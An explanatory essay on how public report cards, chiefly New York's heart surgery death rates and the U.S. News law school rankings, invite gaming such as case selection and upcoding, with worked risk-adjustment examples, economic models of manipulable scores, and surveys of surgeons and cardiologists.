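# Gaming and perverse effects of public report cards: heart surgeons, law schools and AI developers

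## How surgeons and law schools came to be graded in public

A public report card is a published grade, rate or rank that lets outsiders compare named doctors, hospitals, schools or companies. Two American examples have drawn an unusual amount of research. New York State has published heart surgery death rates for its hospitals since 1990, and for individual surgeons since shortly afterwards. Over the same period, the magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked the country's law schools every year. Both report cards changed how the hospitals, surgeons and law schools behaved. Some changes were improvements, but others raised the score while the quality it was meant to measure stayed the same or got worse. Several organizations now grade AI developers on safety in a broadly similar way, and the older cases give some idea of what to expect.

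### Heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania

The coronary arteries carry blood to the heart muscle, and fatty deposits can narrow or block them. Doctors commonly treat this with one of two procedures. In bypass surgery (coronary artery bypass grafting, or CABG), a surgeon uses a length of vein or artery from the patient's leg, arm or chest to route blood around the blockage. In angioplasty (also called percutaneous coronary intervention, or PCI), a cardiologist threads a catheter into the blocked artery and opens it from inside, without opening the chest. Bypass surgery is the more serious procedure. It requires full anesthesia and several weeks of recovery, and a small share of patients die from it. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) note in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* that death is clearly defined and easy to count, which makes it attractive as a measure of quality.

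In 1988 New York's health commissioner saw figures showing that hospitals had differed greatly for years in deaths and complications after heart surgery. Some hospitals might have been giving worse care, or some might have been operating on sicker patients. The federal government had been reporting hospital outcomes since 1986, but it used discharge abstracts, the brief summaries that hospitals file when a patient leaves, which contain little about how ill the patient was beforehand. So in 1989 New York set up its own registry, the Cardiac Surgery Reporting System, in which hospitals record each heart surgery patient's condition before the operation and the result.

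The state first published hospitals' death rates from this registry in December 1990, according to *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003), an economic study of the New York and Pennsylvania report cards. The results first went to the New York Times with numbers in place of the hospitals' names, and the names followed a day later, according to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*.

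Sources disagree on whether individual surgeons' death rates came out in 1991 or 1992, and each date is partly right. The fullest account is *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*, by Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996), who were all involved in the program. The newspaper Newsday sued the health department under the state's freedom of information law to get the figures for individual surgeons. The department resisted, arguing that one surgeon does too few operations in a year for the death rate to mean much. The department lost, and Newsday printed the rates in December 1991. Surgeons were furious. The Cardiac Advisory Committee, the panel of doctors that guides the program, voted overwhelmingly to recommend that hospitals submit their data in a form that hid surgeons' identities.

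That would have ended the grading of surgeons, so the department negotiated. Under an agreement reached in 1992, it pooled three years of operations and named only surgeons who had done at least 200 of them at a single hospital. The public first saw surgeons' names beside death rates in December 1991, and the state has chosen to publish them itself since 1992.

Pennsylvania followed in November 1992, when the state's Health Care Cost Containment Council published a guide to bypass surgery with adjusted death rates for hospitals and surgeons. Dranove and colleagues point out that before 1994 no other state had a compulsory public report card that used clinical data beyond discharge abstracts. Much of the later research depends on this, because it uses the remaining states for comparison.

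New York meanwhile extended the system to angioplasty. It opened a second registry in 1991 or 1992 (accounts differ). The state issued reports on procedures performed in 1995, 1997, 2000 and every later year, according to *Myocardial Revascularization in New York State*, a study that draws on all the state reports.

The reports cover much more than the first list of hospitals did. The New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) gives each hospital's death rates after bypass surgery, heart valve surgery and valve replacement by catheter. It also gives the share of bypass patients readmitted to a hospital within 30 days, death rates by surgeon, and the number of operations each hospital and surgeon performed. A companion report covers angioplasty. The University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative* describes publication as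 annual, but the figures are old when they come out. When two state reports were published in the spring of 2023, West Side Spirit's *Lenox Hill's Cardiac Program Ranked among New York State's Best* (2023) quoted angioplasty results from 2019.

Hospitals advertise their grades. The department's tables put two asterisks beside a death rate that is lower than the state's by more than chance would explain. Northwell Health calls this mark the "prestigious double asterisk" in *Northwell cardiac surgery, cardiology programs rank among New York's best*, and boasts that one of its hospitals was the only one in the state to earn it for catheter valve replacement, with an adjusted death rate of 0.58 percent against 2.22 percent statewide.

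### The risk-adjusted mortality rate

A raw death rate is unfair to any hospital that takes the sickest patients. Risk adjustment is meant to correct for this, and the New York system depends on it.

For every patient the surgical department of the hospital reports about 40 characteristics, or risk factors, such as age and kidney failure. From the records of thousands of earlier patients, state analysts work out which of these go with a higher chance of death and how much weight each should have. They can then give every new patient a predicted probability of dying. It will be far higher for an 80-year-old on dialysis than for a 40-year-old with healthy kidneys. Adding up these probabilities for all of a hospital's patients, and dividing by the number of patients, gives the expected mortality rate: the rate the hospital would have had if its care had been exactly as good as the state's as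 a whole. The published figure is then

**risk-adjusted mortality rate = (observed rate ÷ expected rate) × statewide rate**

Two hospitals from the department's 2015 figures show what the correction does. Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn lost 8 of 255 bypass patients, or 3.14 percent. Buffalo General lost 10 of 474, or 2.11 percent. On the raw figures Buffalo looks much the safer place. But the patients at Maimonides were the most seriously ill in the state, with an expected rate of 2.28 percent against Buffalo's 1.25 percent. The statewide rate that year was 1.56 percent, so the sums are:

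- Maimonides: 3.14 ÷ 2.28 × 1.56 = about 2.1 percent
- Buffalo General: 2.11 ÷ 1.25 × 1.56 = about 2.6 percent

The order has reversed. In plain numbers, the model predicted about six deaths at each hospital; Maimonides had eight and Buffalo had ten.

But neither result proves much. The department prints each rate with a 95 percent confidence interval, the range in which the true rate plausibly lies, and both hospitals' intervals include the state average. Of the 38 hospitals that did bypass surgery in 2015, none was significantly better than the state average and only one was significantly worse, a Brooklyn hospital where 6 of 36 patients died. One death among 31 patients at an Upstate hospital produced an adjusted rate of 4.75 percent, with an interval from 0.06 to 26.44 percent.

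The same difficulty is worse for individual surgeons, which is why the department fought Newsday. Even with the three-year rule, a surgeon who has done exactly 200 bypass operations on average patients would expect about three deaths at the 2013–2015 death rate of 1.54 percent. One more or one fewer death would change the surgeon's published figure by about a third.

The formula's observed rate is based on a count of deaths, which the department can check against death registers. The expected rate depends on what hospitals record about their patients' health. The department audits samples of medical records, but the hospital still supplies the information that determines how leniently it is graded. The adjustment also includes only the risk factors on the form, so it misses any additional frailty that a surgeon can see in a patient.

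### The U.S. News law school formula

U.S. News published its first college rankings in 1983, based only on surveys of reputation, and in 1988 began an annual ranking that also used statistics. It ranked law schools once in 1987 and has ranked them every year since 1990, when it started an annual issue on graduate and professional schools. The sociologists Espeland and Sauder report in *Rating the Rankings* (2009) that the magazine came to hold a near monopoly on ranking law schools. Business schools have half a dozen prominent rankings and can choose which one to quote. In Espeland and Sauder's in-depth interviews with law school administrators and students, one second-year student named the magazine when asked to define a prestigious school.

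In *Law school administrators would like al-Qaeda to go after U.S. News* (2016), a Good Authority interview about their later book, they describe a four-part formula whose general structure had held for twenty years, though the magazine had adjusted it, sometimes to discourage gaming. The weights below applied for most of the 2000s and 2010s.

| Component | Weight | What went into it (percentage points) | Who supplied the figures |
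|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 40% | Ratings by law school deans and professors (25); ratings by lawyers and judges (15) | The magazine's own surveys |
| Selectivity | 25% | Median score on the Law School Admission Test, or LSAT (12.5); median undergraduate grades (10); share of applicants accepted (2.5) | The schools |
| Placement | 20% | Graduates in work nine months after graduation (14) and at graduation (4); success in the bar examination, which licenses lawyers (2) | The schools |
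| Faculty resources | 15% | Spending per student (11.25); students per teacher (3); library holdings (0.75) | The schools |

Schools thus supplied the figures that made up 60 percent of the score. The largest single item was the opinion of deans and professors, who were rating their competitors. The median LSAT score counted for more than six times as much as bar passage, even though a law school has far more influence over whether its graduates pass the bar than over how its applicants did on the LSAT.

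The magazine combined all this into one number and ranked the schools by it. Espeland and Sauder found that a tenth of a point on one criterion could change a school's rank or drop it into a lower tier. U.S. News gave different ranks to schools with nearly identical scores, whereas New York, which used confidence intervals, did not distinguish 37 of its 38 hospitals from the state average.

### Who was supposed to use the grades, and how

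The New York health department writes its reports for patients, their families and health care providers, and encourages doctors to discuss the figures with patients. It has also sent the reports to the state's cardiologists, who usually decide which surgeon a patient will see. Insurers and large employers use such data to choose which hospitals and doctors to cover. U.S. News wrote its rankings for prospective students, who face an expensive decision with little firsthand knowledge, but employers, alumni, university trustees and state legislators soon began using them too.

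The simplest argument for publication is that patients and students, who cannot judge quality for themselves, will use a comparison to choose better providers, and the worse ones will have to improve or lose business. In New York the early evidence for this was thin. Chassin and colleagues report that hospitals with death rates significantly above the state average treated 8.7 percent of bypass patients in 1989 and 9.5 percent in 1993. The share treated at hospitals with rates significantly below the average rose from 15.7 to 17.0 percent. The hospitals in each group can change from year to year, but the result was similar when the department followed the hospitals it had singled out in 1990. Dranove and colleagues, however, cite research in which highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained market share.

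Publication can also work through embarrassment, even if no patient reads the report, because surgeons and hospital boards do not want to be at the bottom of a list in the newspaper. Chassin and colleagues complain that early reporters ranked the hospitals by number and treated meaningless differences of a few tenths of a percentage point as important. From 1992 the department worked hard to teach journalists to read the figures. Law schools felt the pressure at least as strongly. Espeland and Sauder say that deans and other administrators lost their jobs over disappointing ranks, so even a dean who thought the formula worthless had good reason to take it seriously.

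The officials in New York put most weight on learning. Chassin and colleagues saw the program as a way to give heart surgery departments comparative data that would spur them to improve. A hospital that learns its death rate is twice what its patients' condition predicts has a reason to find out why, and the Cardiac Advisory Committee can visit or recommend outside consultants. Supporters of U.S. News similarly argued that a school could use the figures to find its weak points. But learning does not obviously require publication. Leivaditis and colleagues describe how heart surgeons had kept records of their results since the 1950s and reviewed deaths in closed meetings to learn without assigning blame. Publishing the results added a penalty for a bad number, which gave surgeons a reason to care about the number for its own sake.

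### Gaming and real improvement

Gaming means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Espeland and Sauder give the example of a college whose rank depended partly on the share of alumni who donate. It offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher for a $1 gift. This raised the donation rate, but the college lost four dollars on each donor and nobody's education improved. Gaming includes lying about the figures, but much of it involves accurate figures, as in this case.

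Real improvement raises the score because the thing being measured has got better. For example, a hospital traces deaths to a fault in its care after surgery and corrects it, and fewer patients die. A rough way to tell real improvement from gaming is to ask whether the change would still be worth making if nobody published the result. By that test, the hospital's correction is clearly a real improvement and the sandwich vouchers are gaming.

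Many cases are harder to judge. The New York health department's 2018 report lists the good things hospitals have done in response to their results, and the first is that they have "refined patient criteria." That could mean surgeons stopped operating on people who were likely to die during surgery and had little to gain. It could just as easily mean they began turning away people the operation would have helped, because those patients might raise the surgeon's death rate. Either change would lower the death rate among patients who had the operation. Nobody can tell from the rate alone which happened, because the registry doesn't include patients whom every surgeon refuses. Finding out would require learning what happened to those patients.

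The amount and kind of gaming possible depend on what is being graded. New York grades an outcome, whether the patient is alive 30 days after surgery. This is very close to what patients care about and is hard to fake, so the main openings for gaming are the choice of patients and the description of how ill they were. U.S. News mostly grades inputs and opinions. Reputation, selectivity and resources made up 80 percent of its classic formula, and a school could raise all three without teaching its students more law. The formula did not adjust the remaining 20 percent, jobs and bar results, for students' ability on arrival, so a school could improve those figures too by admitting different students.

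## Why a grade can rise when performance does not

New York's adjusted death rate depends on which patients a surgeon operates on, how well the surgeon and the hospital treat them, how the hospital describes their health beforehand, and whether its records are true. Surgeons and hospitals can use each of these to improve a score without improving care overall. A surgeon can turn away patients who are likely to raise the death rate, which is case selection. A hospital can move effort from work that nobody measures to work that counts towards the grade. It can treat the same patients in the same way but record them as sicker, which is upcoding, or stretch a category so that more cases count as successes, which is redefinition. It can also report false data. Law schools can improve their scores in the same four ways. A school can admit different students, move money from teaching to recruitment,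 count a brief job in its own library as employment, or make up an LSAT median.

### Three reasons to refuse a sick patient

Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why surgeons may refuse sick patients even when report cards adjust for risk. The adjustment should make selecting patients pointless, because it compares a surgeon's actual death rate with an expected rate that is higher for sicker patients.

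Doctors know more about a patient than any database holds. A registry may accurately record that someone has diabetes or heart failure but not how severe or complicated the case is. *Hospital report cards* (Chen and Sivey, 2021) adds that doctors can see how fast a patient walks and feel how strong the patient's grip is, both of which are associated with the risk of dying. Two patients can therefore look identical on the state's form and have very different prospects. A surgeon who can tell them apart can improve the published rate by accepting the one who will do better than predicted and refusing the other.

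Weak surgeons have a further motive to avoid very sick patients, even if they know no more than the state does. If skill matters most for the sickest patients, a weak surgeon who operates only on fairly healthy people will have nearly the same results as a strong one, and readers of the report card will struggle to tell them apart. Dranove and colleagues admit that the evidence for this assumption about skill is circumstantial. They cite research in which sick patients were more willing than others to pay and travel for a high-quality hospital, presumably because they had more to gain.

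Finally, surgeons may fear bad luck. A few chance deaths can put a competent surgeon at the bottom of a published list and ruin their reputation, while a run of good luck brings a smaller gain. If the results of sick patients vary more around the prediction, a cautious surgeon will prefer healthier ones even when the prediction is right on average.

### A surgeon with ten frail patients

In an invented example, a surgeon has 200 patients who might have bypass surgery. For 190 of them, the risk of dying is 2 percent, as the state's model predicts. The other ten are frail, and the model predicts a 10 percent risk for them when their true risk is 20 percent.

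If the surgeon operates on everyone, an average of 3.8 ordinary patients and 2.0 frail ones will die, or 5.8 in all. The model predicts 3.8 + 1.0 = 4.8 deaths. With a statewide death rate of 2.4 percent, the published rate is 5.8 ÷ 4.8 × 2.4 = 2.90 percent. If the surgeon refuses the ten frail patients, observed and predicted deaths are both 3.8 and the published rate drops to the state average of 2.40 percent, even though the surgeon's skill has not improved.

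The outcome for the ten patients who go without the operation depends on their alternatives. If 35 percent of them die, that is 3.5 deaths instead of the 2.0 expected with surgery. Deaths among the original 200 then rise by a quarter, from 5.8 to 7.3, even though the published rate has fallen by a sixth.

| What happens | Reported deaths | Predicted deaths | Published rate | True deaths among all 200 |
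|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon operates on all 200 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 2.90% | 5.8 |
| The surgeon refuses the frail ten, who go without surgery | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.40% | 7.3 |
| The surgeon refuses the frail ten, and a better surgeon operates on them with a 10% death rate | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.40% | 4.8 |
| The surgeon operates on all 200, and the hospital records an extra risk factor for 20 ordinary patients | 5.8 | 5.2 | 2.68% | 5.8 |
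| The surgeon operates on all 200, and the hospital leaves out one death | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.40% | 5.8 |

Upcoding lowers the published rate by raising the number of predicted deaths. If recording an extra risk factor raises the predicted risk of 20 ordinary patients from 2 to 4 percent, predicted deaths go up by 0.4 and the published rate falls to 2.68 percent, even though nobody's care has changed. Whether this is gaming depends on whether the patients really had the condition. If they did, and the hospital used to be careless about recording it, the new rate is more accurate.

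The surgeon gains from refusing these patients only because the model predicts that 10 percent will die with surgery, when the true figure is 20 percent. If the model had predicted 20 percent, the surgeon's rate would be 2.40 percent with or without the frail patients. If it had predicted 25 percent, operating on them would lower the rate to 2.21 percent, and the surgeon would benefit from seeking such patients out. Whether refusal harms the patients depends on how many would die without surgery, which here is 35 percent, compared with 20 percent with it. If only 10 percent would die without surgery, refusing the ten patients would prevent one death, so it would be the right decision as well as improving the surgeon's score.

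The model's 10 percent prediction is an average over everyone in the state who looks the same on the form. A surgeon with a typical mix of such patients is not penalized for taking them. The penalty falls on a surgeon who attracts the frailer ones, perhaps because other doctors know that this surgeon accepts hard cases. But the 10 percent might be what an average surgeon achieves with exactly these patients, in which case the extra deaths are due to this surgeon's lack of skill. Nobody could tell from the registry which explanation is right, because the arithmetic is the same for both.

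The difference matters a great deal to the patients. If the surgeon lacks the skill to treat them, they would be better off with someone else, as in the table's third row. A report card could bring the sickest patients and the best surgeons together, which Dranove and colleagues call matching, because those patients have the most reason to look for the best surgeons and those surgeons have the least reason to turn them away. They also allow that surgeons may have been operating on too many very sick people before anyone published their rates, in which case some refusals would do good.

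One additional death in the original caseload raises the published rate by half a percentage point, as much as refusing all ten frail patients lowers it. Chance makes the number of deaths in such a caseload vary by about 2.3 either way, or more than a full point on the rate. Refusing ten patients would therefore rarely be enough for a surgeon to escape or earn one of New York's marks for a rate significantly different from the average. The gain would be more visible on the ranked lists that newspapers printed in the early years.

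Bad luck is a weaker reason for refusing patients under New York's formula than Dranove and colleagues suggest, unless surgeons think about one operation at a time, as they may well do. For a single operation, the fear of a chance death is easy to understand. If a surgeon with four deaths, the number the model predicted, accepts a patient with a correctly predicted risk of 20 percent, the surgeon's rate will rise from 2.40 to 2.86 percent if the patient dies and fall to 2.29 percent if the patient lives. The two outcomes balance on average, but there is a one-in-five chance of the large rise. Over a whole caseload, this fear is largely mistaken, because each actual death counts for less when more deaths are predicted. Adding ten frail patients with correctly predicted risks to the 190 ordinary ones would reduce the typical chance variation in the rate from about 1.2 points to 1.0.

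### Giving credit for patients who benefit

One response to case selection is to change what the score counts. Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, analyze a provider who decides whom to treat and a regulator who can only choose the score. They find two faults in grading providers by the average result of the patients they treat. The score does not account for what would have happened to those patients without treatment, so a provider can score well by treating people who don't need it. A provider can also raise the average by treating only the patients with the best prospects.

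Their alternative is to estimate how each treated patient would have fared without treatment, subtract that from the actual result, and add up the differences:

**score = sum over treated patients of (actual result − estimated result without treatment)**

In the surgeon's case, 3.5 of the ten frail patients would die without surgery and 2.0 would die with it, so operating on them adds 1.5 lives to the score. The surgeon would now lose that gain by refusing them. Wang and colleagues prove that a provider who maximizes this total will treat exactly the patients who benefit, as long as the estimates are right on average and the provider knows nothing about the patients that the regulator doesn't.

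The scores were tested in simulations based on the records of 300 horses with colic, some of which had surgery, with survival counted as +1 and death as −1. A provider maximizing the average result produced no benefit compared with treating no horses. Maximizing the average benefit produced a benefit of only 0.008, because the provider operated on just 0.4 percent of the horses, those with the most to gain. Maximizing the total benefit produced 0.148, which fell to 0.100 when the regulator knew nothing about the individual horses.

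The remedy depends on that last figure, so it has the same weakness as risk adjustment. Suppose the regulator overlooks the frailty of the surgeon's ten patients and estimates that only 15 percent would die without surgery. The surgeon then gets credit for 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 lives and will again prefer to refuse them. More data doesn't always help. In a second simulation, based on a stroke trial, telling the regulator the patients' age and sex gave a worse result than telling it nothing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to New York, however, because the average result that Wang and colleagues criticize has no risk adjustment, while New York's ratings do.

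### Work that nobody measures

Case selection requires a choice of patients or students, but people in almost any job can shift effort toward what is measured. The standard theory comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which tries to explain why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage even where the employer could measure output. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well.

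In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and bears a personal cost that depends on all of them. The employer sees only noisy measures of the results and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus rate for each measure. The worker puts effort into each task up to the point where the bonus for a little more equals the cost of a little more. The employer, knowing this, chooses the bonus rates that give the largest joint gain. With several tasks, the best rates are

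**α = (I + r[Cᵢⱼ]Σ)⁻¹B′**

Here α is the list of bonus rates, and B′ lists how much a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The table [Cᵢⱼ] gives how much the cost of extra effort on one task rises with extra effort on the same task or another. Σ describes the noise in the measures, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

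The equation is easier to read for a teacher with two tasks. Task 1 is basic skills, which a test measures with noise σ₁². Task 2 is higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The best bonus rate for test scores is then

**α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))**

The denominator reflects the older theory, in which the bonus should be smaller when the test is noisier or the teacher dislikes risk more. The numerator adds the effect of the second task. C₁₂ measures how far the two tasks compete for the teacher's time and energy. If C₁₂ is zero, they don't compete, and the employer can ignore the unmeasured task in setting the bonus. If the two tasks are equally valuable, the teacher is indifferent to risk, and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, then the bonus should be half of what the test results are worth. If C₁₂ is negative, teaching one skill makes it easier to teach the other, and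 the bonus should be larger than it would be for basic skills alone.

In the extreme case, every hour a teacher spends on one task is an hour lost to the other, so any bonus for test scores will draw all of the teacher's effort away from thinking skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, meaning that the job is worthless without it, the employer should pay a fixed wage. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk and the measure is perfectly reliable. They assume that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus, which seems reasonable for surgeons and law professors.

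Unlike a bonus, a report card creates an incentive whose strength nobody sets. U.S. News chooses the weights in its formula, but applicants, employers and trustees decide how much a rank matters. If they start to care more about rank, schools have a stronger incentive to neglect unmeasured work, and the magazine can weaken that incentive only if it stops publishing the rankings.

The theory also suggests that shifting effort from unmeasured to measured work is a greater danger in law schools than in heart surgery. Better nursing after an operation probably prevents strokes and infections as well as deaths, so work that lowers the measured death rate often improves unmeasured outcomes too. In law schools, however, spending on scholarships to attract applicants with high LSAT scores competes with spending on teaching.

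Holmstrom and Milgrom mention manipulation of the measures mainly in passing. They point out that if a worker can waste effort on inflating a measure, the employer should weaken the bonus to balance the waste against the useful work. Their only real case is a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who cheated in 1989 by giving students the answers to questions on a statewide test to get a better performance rating.

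### Scoring people who know the formula

Publishers can try to allow for gaming when they design a score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask how heavily someone should rely on a figure that the people behind it can inflate. In their model the observed figure is

**x = η + mβγ**

where η is the natural level, the figure each person would have without trying to affect it. β is the weight that the designer puts on the figure, and γ is the person's gaming ability. The constant m says how strongly people in general respond to incentives. In slides for a talk, Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, include under gaming ability the skill to manipulate, the private gain from a better result and the willingness to cheat.

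Gaming makes grades hard to interpret because some institutions are better at it than others. If all were equally good at it, every figure would rise by the same amount and the designer could subtract it. A law school with a high employment figure may be good at finding its graduates jobs or at counting them in ways that raise the figure, and a reader can't tell which. Giving a figure more weight in the grade makes this worse, because it increases inflation most where the figure was easiest to inflate.

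Frankel and Kartik give a numerical example. A naive designer finds that the figure tracks the natural level one for one before anyone games it, and so sets its weight, β, to 1. People respond, the relationship weakens, and the designer lowers the weight to fit the new data. People respond again, and the process might settle at β = 0.7, where the weight is the one that best fits the data it produces. But the designer can do better by committing to a lower weight, say 0.6. People then have less reason to game, so the best fit to the data would be about 0.75, and the designer has to resist raising the weight to match.

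Lowering the weight from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the error modestly. Suppose the natural level has a variance of 1, gaming ability is unrelated to it and has a variance of 0.87, and m is 1. If the designer also corrects for the average amount of inflation, the average squared error at a weight of β is (1 − β)² + 0.87β⁴. The error is 0.30 at a weight of 0.7 and 0.27 at 0.6. Under the naive rule it is 0.87, compared with 1 if the designer ignored the figure altogether, so the naive designer learns very little from data that looked perfect at the start.

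Attention makes the problem worse. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, show that as the stakes rise, people's figures reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural level. A new audience can therefore make the figures less informative for the original one. When trustees and state legislators began using a ranking written for prospective students, they gave schools more reason to game it and may have left the students with a worse guide.

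Most report cards combine several indicators. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the theory to this case and mentions hospitals and law schools as examples of gaming. In its model, inflating indicator j by an amount dⱼ raises the score by bⱼdⱼ, where bⱼ is the indicator's weight. The effort this takes offsets dⱼ²/(2δⱼ) of the person's gain, where δⱼ is their ability to distort that indicator. The person does best by choosing dⱼ = bⱼδⱼ. Doubling the weight therefore doubles the distortion and quadruples its effect on the score, because each unit of distortion also counts twice as much.

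The most accurate score therefore gives some indicators less weight than a statistician would, to discourage distortion, and others more, to keep the score right on average. The reduction is largest for indicators that would be very informative if nobody gamed them but that some participants can distort much more easily than others. This works only if readers see only the total. Anyone who could see the separate indicators would reweight them, which would bring back the temptation to distort. Ball's publisher is in much the same position as U.S. News, since it can fix the formula but can't control what readers do with the result.

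Another option is to hide the weights. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't predict the examination. In their model, a worker has two tasks and privately knows which is easier. If the employer announces fixed weights, the worker will concentrate too much on the easier task. If the employer draws the weights at random after the work is done, a cautious worker will spread effort across both tasks as insurance, but the employer has to pay the worker extra for bearing the uncertainty. They find that hidden weights aren't worth the extra pay if the worker has no private knowledge, cares little about risk, or does work for which balance isn't very important.

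Frankel and Kartik, like Ball, treat every attempt to raise a figure as waste, and the only aim in their models is an accurate score. A health department also wants surgeons to improve, so weighting death rates heavily might be worth some gaming if it leads hospitals to fix problems that cause deaths.

### When publication does more good than harm

*Monopolistic Competition When Price and Quality are Imperfectly Observable* (Dranove and Satterthwaite, 1992) describes a market in which sellers choose both price and quality, and buyers search with imperfect information about each. Making either one clearer can leave people better or worse off. When buyers get better information about prices, sellers can compete so hard on price that quality ends up far too low. Dranove and colleagues say the same paper also gives conditions under which report cards on quality improve welfare in the long run.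 The danger is one-sided information, and a published death rate is one-sided too if patients also care about things it doesn't cover.

Chen and Sivey put real improvement and case selection into the same model. Two hospitals receive a fixed fee for each patient and compete for patients, who choose the hospital that looks better. The quality that patients perceive is

**perceived quality = true quality + a × (share of high-severity patients refused) + noise**

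where a measures how imperfect the risk adjustment is. A report card reduces the noise, so patients respond more strongly to differences between the hospitals. A hospital can then attract patients by improving its care or by turning away the sickest.

Chen and Sivey find that a report card always raises true quality but only sometimes causes case selection. The first small improvement in quality costs a hospital almost nothing, but it loses a fee for every patient it refuses. It therefore starts refusing patients only when the report card is informative enough to attract many others. With perfect risk adjustment, no hospital refuses anyone.

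If each improvement in quality benefits patients as much as the last, more information always helps patients as a group, although the sick people whom hospitals refuse are worse off. If each improvement benefits patients less than the last, more information can eventually do harm, because the harm from refusals outweighs the small gains for everyone else. Patients do best where risk adjustment is good, improving care is easy and refusing patients is difficult, for example because auditors ask hospitals to justify it.

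Two of the assumptions are doubtful for New York. One is that all hospitals are equally good at improving their care, so the model has no weak hospital with a special reason to conceal its quality by choosing easy cases. Chen (2011), in *Why are health care report cards so bad (good)?*, finds that differences in providers' ability matter less than differences in the patients they receive. If two unequal providers get the same mix of patients, report cards with several measures can reveal which is better without causing either to refuse anyone. But if referring doctors send them different patients, even the better provider may have to turn some away to prove its quality.

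The other doubtful assumption is that patients change hospitals in response to report cards. In Chen and Sivey's model, competition for patients produces both improvement and case selection, but the officials who ran New York's program found little sign in its early years that patients were leaving hospitals with high death rates. If hospitals and surgeons did respond, they probably did so out of concern for their reputations, and the model does not predict whether a surgeon afraid of embarrassment will try to improve care or avoid the patients most likely to die.

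## What doctors and deans said they did

From the mid-1990s, medical researchers surveyed heart surgeons and cardiologists in Pennsylvania and New York about the report cards, and Espeland and Sauder interviewed deans and staff at law schools across the country about the rankings. Many surgeons said they had refused patients because of the report cards, and many deans said they had spent money on their school's rank that would have done more good elsewhere. Most of these people disliked the report cards and had reason to make them look harmful.

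### Surgeons and high-risk bypass patients

Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed Pennsylvania's heart surgeons and cardiologists after the state began publishing its guide to bypass surgery. Sixty-three percent of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59 percent of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for such patients.

The two figures support each other because they come from both sides of a referral. The surgeons had a grievance against the guide, but the cardiologists, whom it did not grade, also reported more trouble finding surgeons for very sick patients. Neither figure measures how often surgeons refused patients. A surgeon can feel less willing and still operate, and a cardiologist who has to ask three surgeons has had more trouble, but the patient still gets the operation.

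Burack and colleagues surveyed 150 New York heart surgeons in 1997, and 104 (69 percent) answered. Of those, 62 percent said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the past year mainly because of public reporting.

Surgeons who felt strongly about the subject may have been more likely to answer. If none of the 46 who didn't respond had refused anyone, the share would drop from 62 to about 43 percent, which is still large. The response rate was good for a survey of doctors. In *Response rates to mail surveys published in medical journals*, Asch found an average of 54 percent in published surveys of physicians, and warned that a response rate is at best an indirect guide to how much the missing answers matter.

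Burack and colleagues also asked the surgeons to compare bypass surgery with the repair of an aortic dissection. A dissection is a tear in the inner lining of the aorta, the body's largest artery, which lets blood force the layers of its wall apart. Many patients who have the repair die, but New York did not publish death rates for it. Leivaditis and colleagues report that 66 percent of the surgeons were less willing to take a high-risk bypass patient than a dissection patient who was equally likely to die.

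This comparison is the strongest evidence in any of the surveys. Even without a report card, surgeons would hesitate over dangerous operations for many reasons, such as fear of a lawsuit and dislike of losing patients. Those reasons apply about equally to two operations with the same risk, so they can't easily explain why a surgeon would accept one and balk at the other. Comparing each surgeon's own answers also removes differences in skill and nerve between surgeons. And surgeons can say which patient they would rather take without having to work out, months later, why they refused a particular patient.

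A dissection close to the heart usually kills within days or weeks without surgery, whereas blocked coronary arteries can often be treated with angioplasty or drugs instead. Surgeons might therefore accept a patient with a dissection more readily even in a state without public report cards. Asking surgeons in such a state the same question would have shown how much of the 66 percent had nothing to do with reporting.

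We can't tell from this how many patients surgeons refused, because "at least one" could mean one or twenty. A surgeon who only just met New York's threshold of 200 operations in three years would do about 67 a year, so a single refusal would be about one patient in 70. Several surgeons may also have refused the same patient, and another may then have accepted them. The refusals by 62 percent of surgeons could therefore have had a very small effect on who had surgery, or a large one.

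### Cardiologists and angioplasty

Narins and colleagues sent an anonymous questionnaire to all 186 cardiologists in New York's angioplasty report for 1998–2000, and 120 answered. They published the results in *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making* (2005). *Publication of mortality data affects angioplasty rates* (Robeznieks, 2005) quotes two of the statements that the cardiologists had to agree or disagree with.

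In a questionnaire, cardiologists were asked whether they agreed that knowing their death rates would be public influenced whether they treated critically ill patients with high expected death rates, such as those in cardiogenic shock, when the heart fails to pump enough blood. Of those who responded, 47.5 percent agreed strongly, 31.7 percent agreed and 19.2 percent disagreed. Even if every cardiologist who didn't respond would have disagreed, about half of those in the state's report would still have said they were influenced.

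But "influences" is vague. A cardiologist who hesitated but went ahead could agree with the statement. So could one who had stopped treating patients whom angioplasty was unlikely to save, which would be an improvement. Narins and colleagues also report that the cardiologists had become more reluctant to treat critically ill patients, and 83 percent agreed that patients who might benefit from angioplasty may not get it because of public reporting. That is closer to evidence of harm, but it is an opinion about the profession as a whole, and a cardiologist who had never refused anyone could hold it. The survey did not measure angioplasty rates, despite Robeznieks's title.

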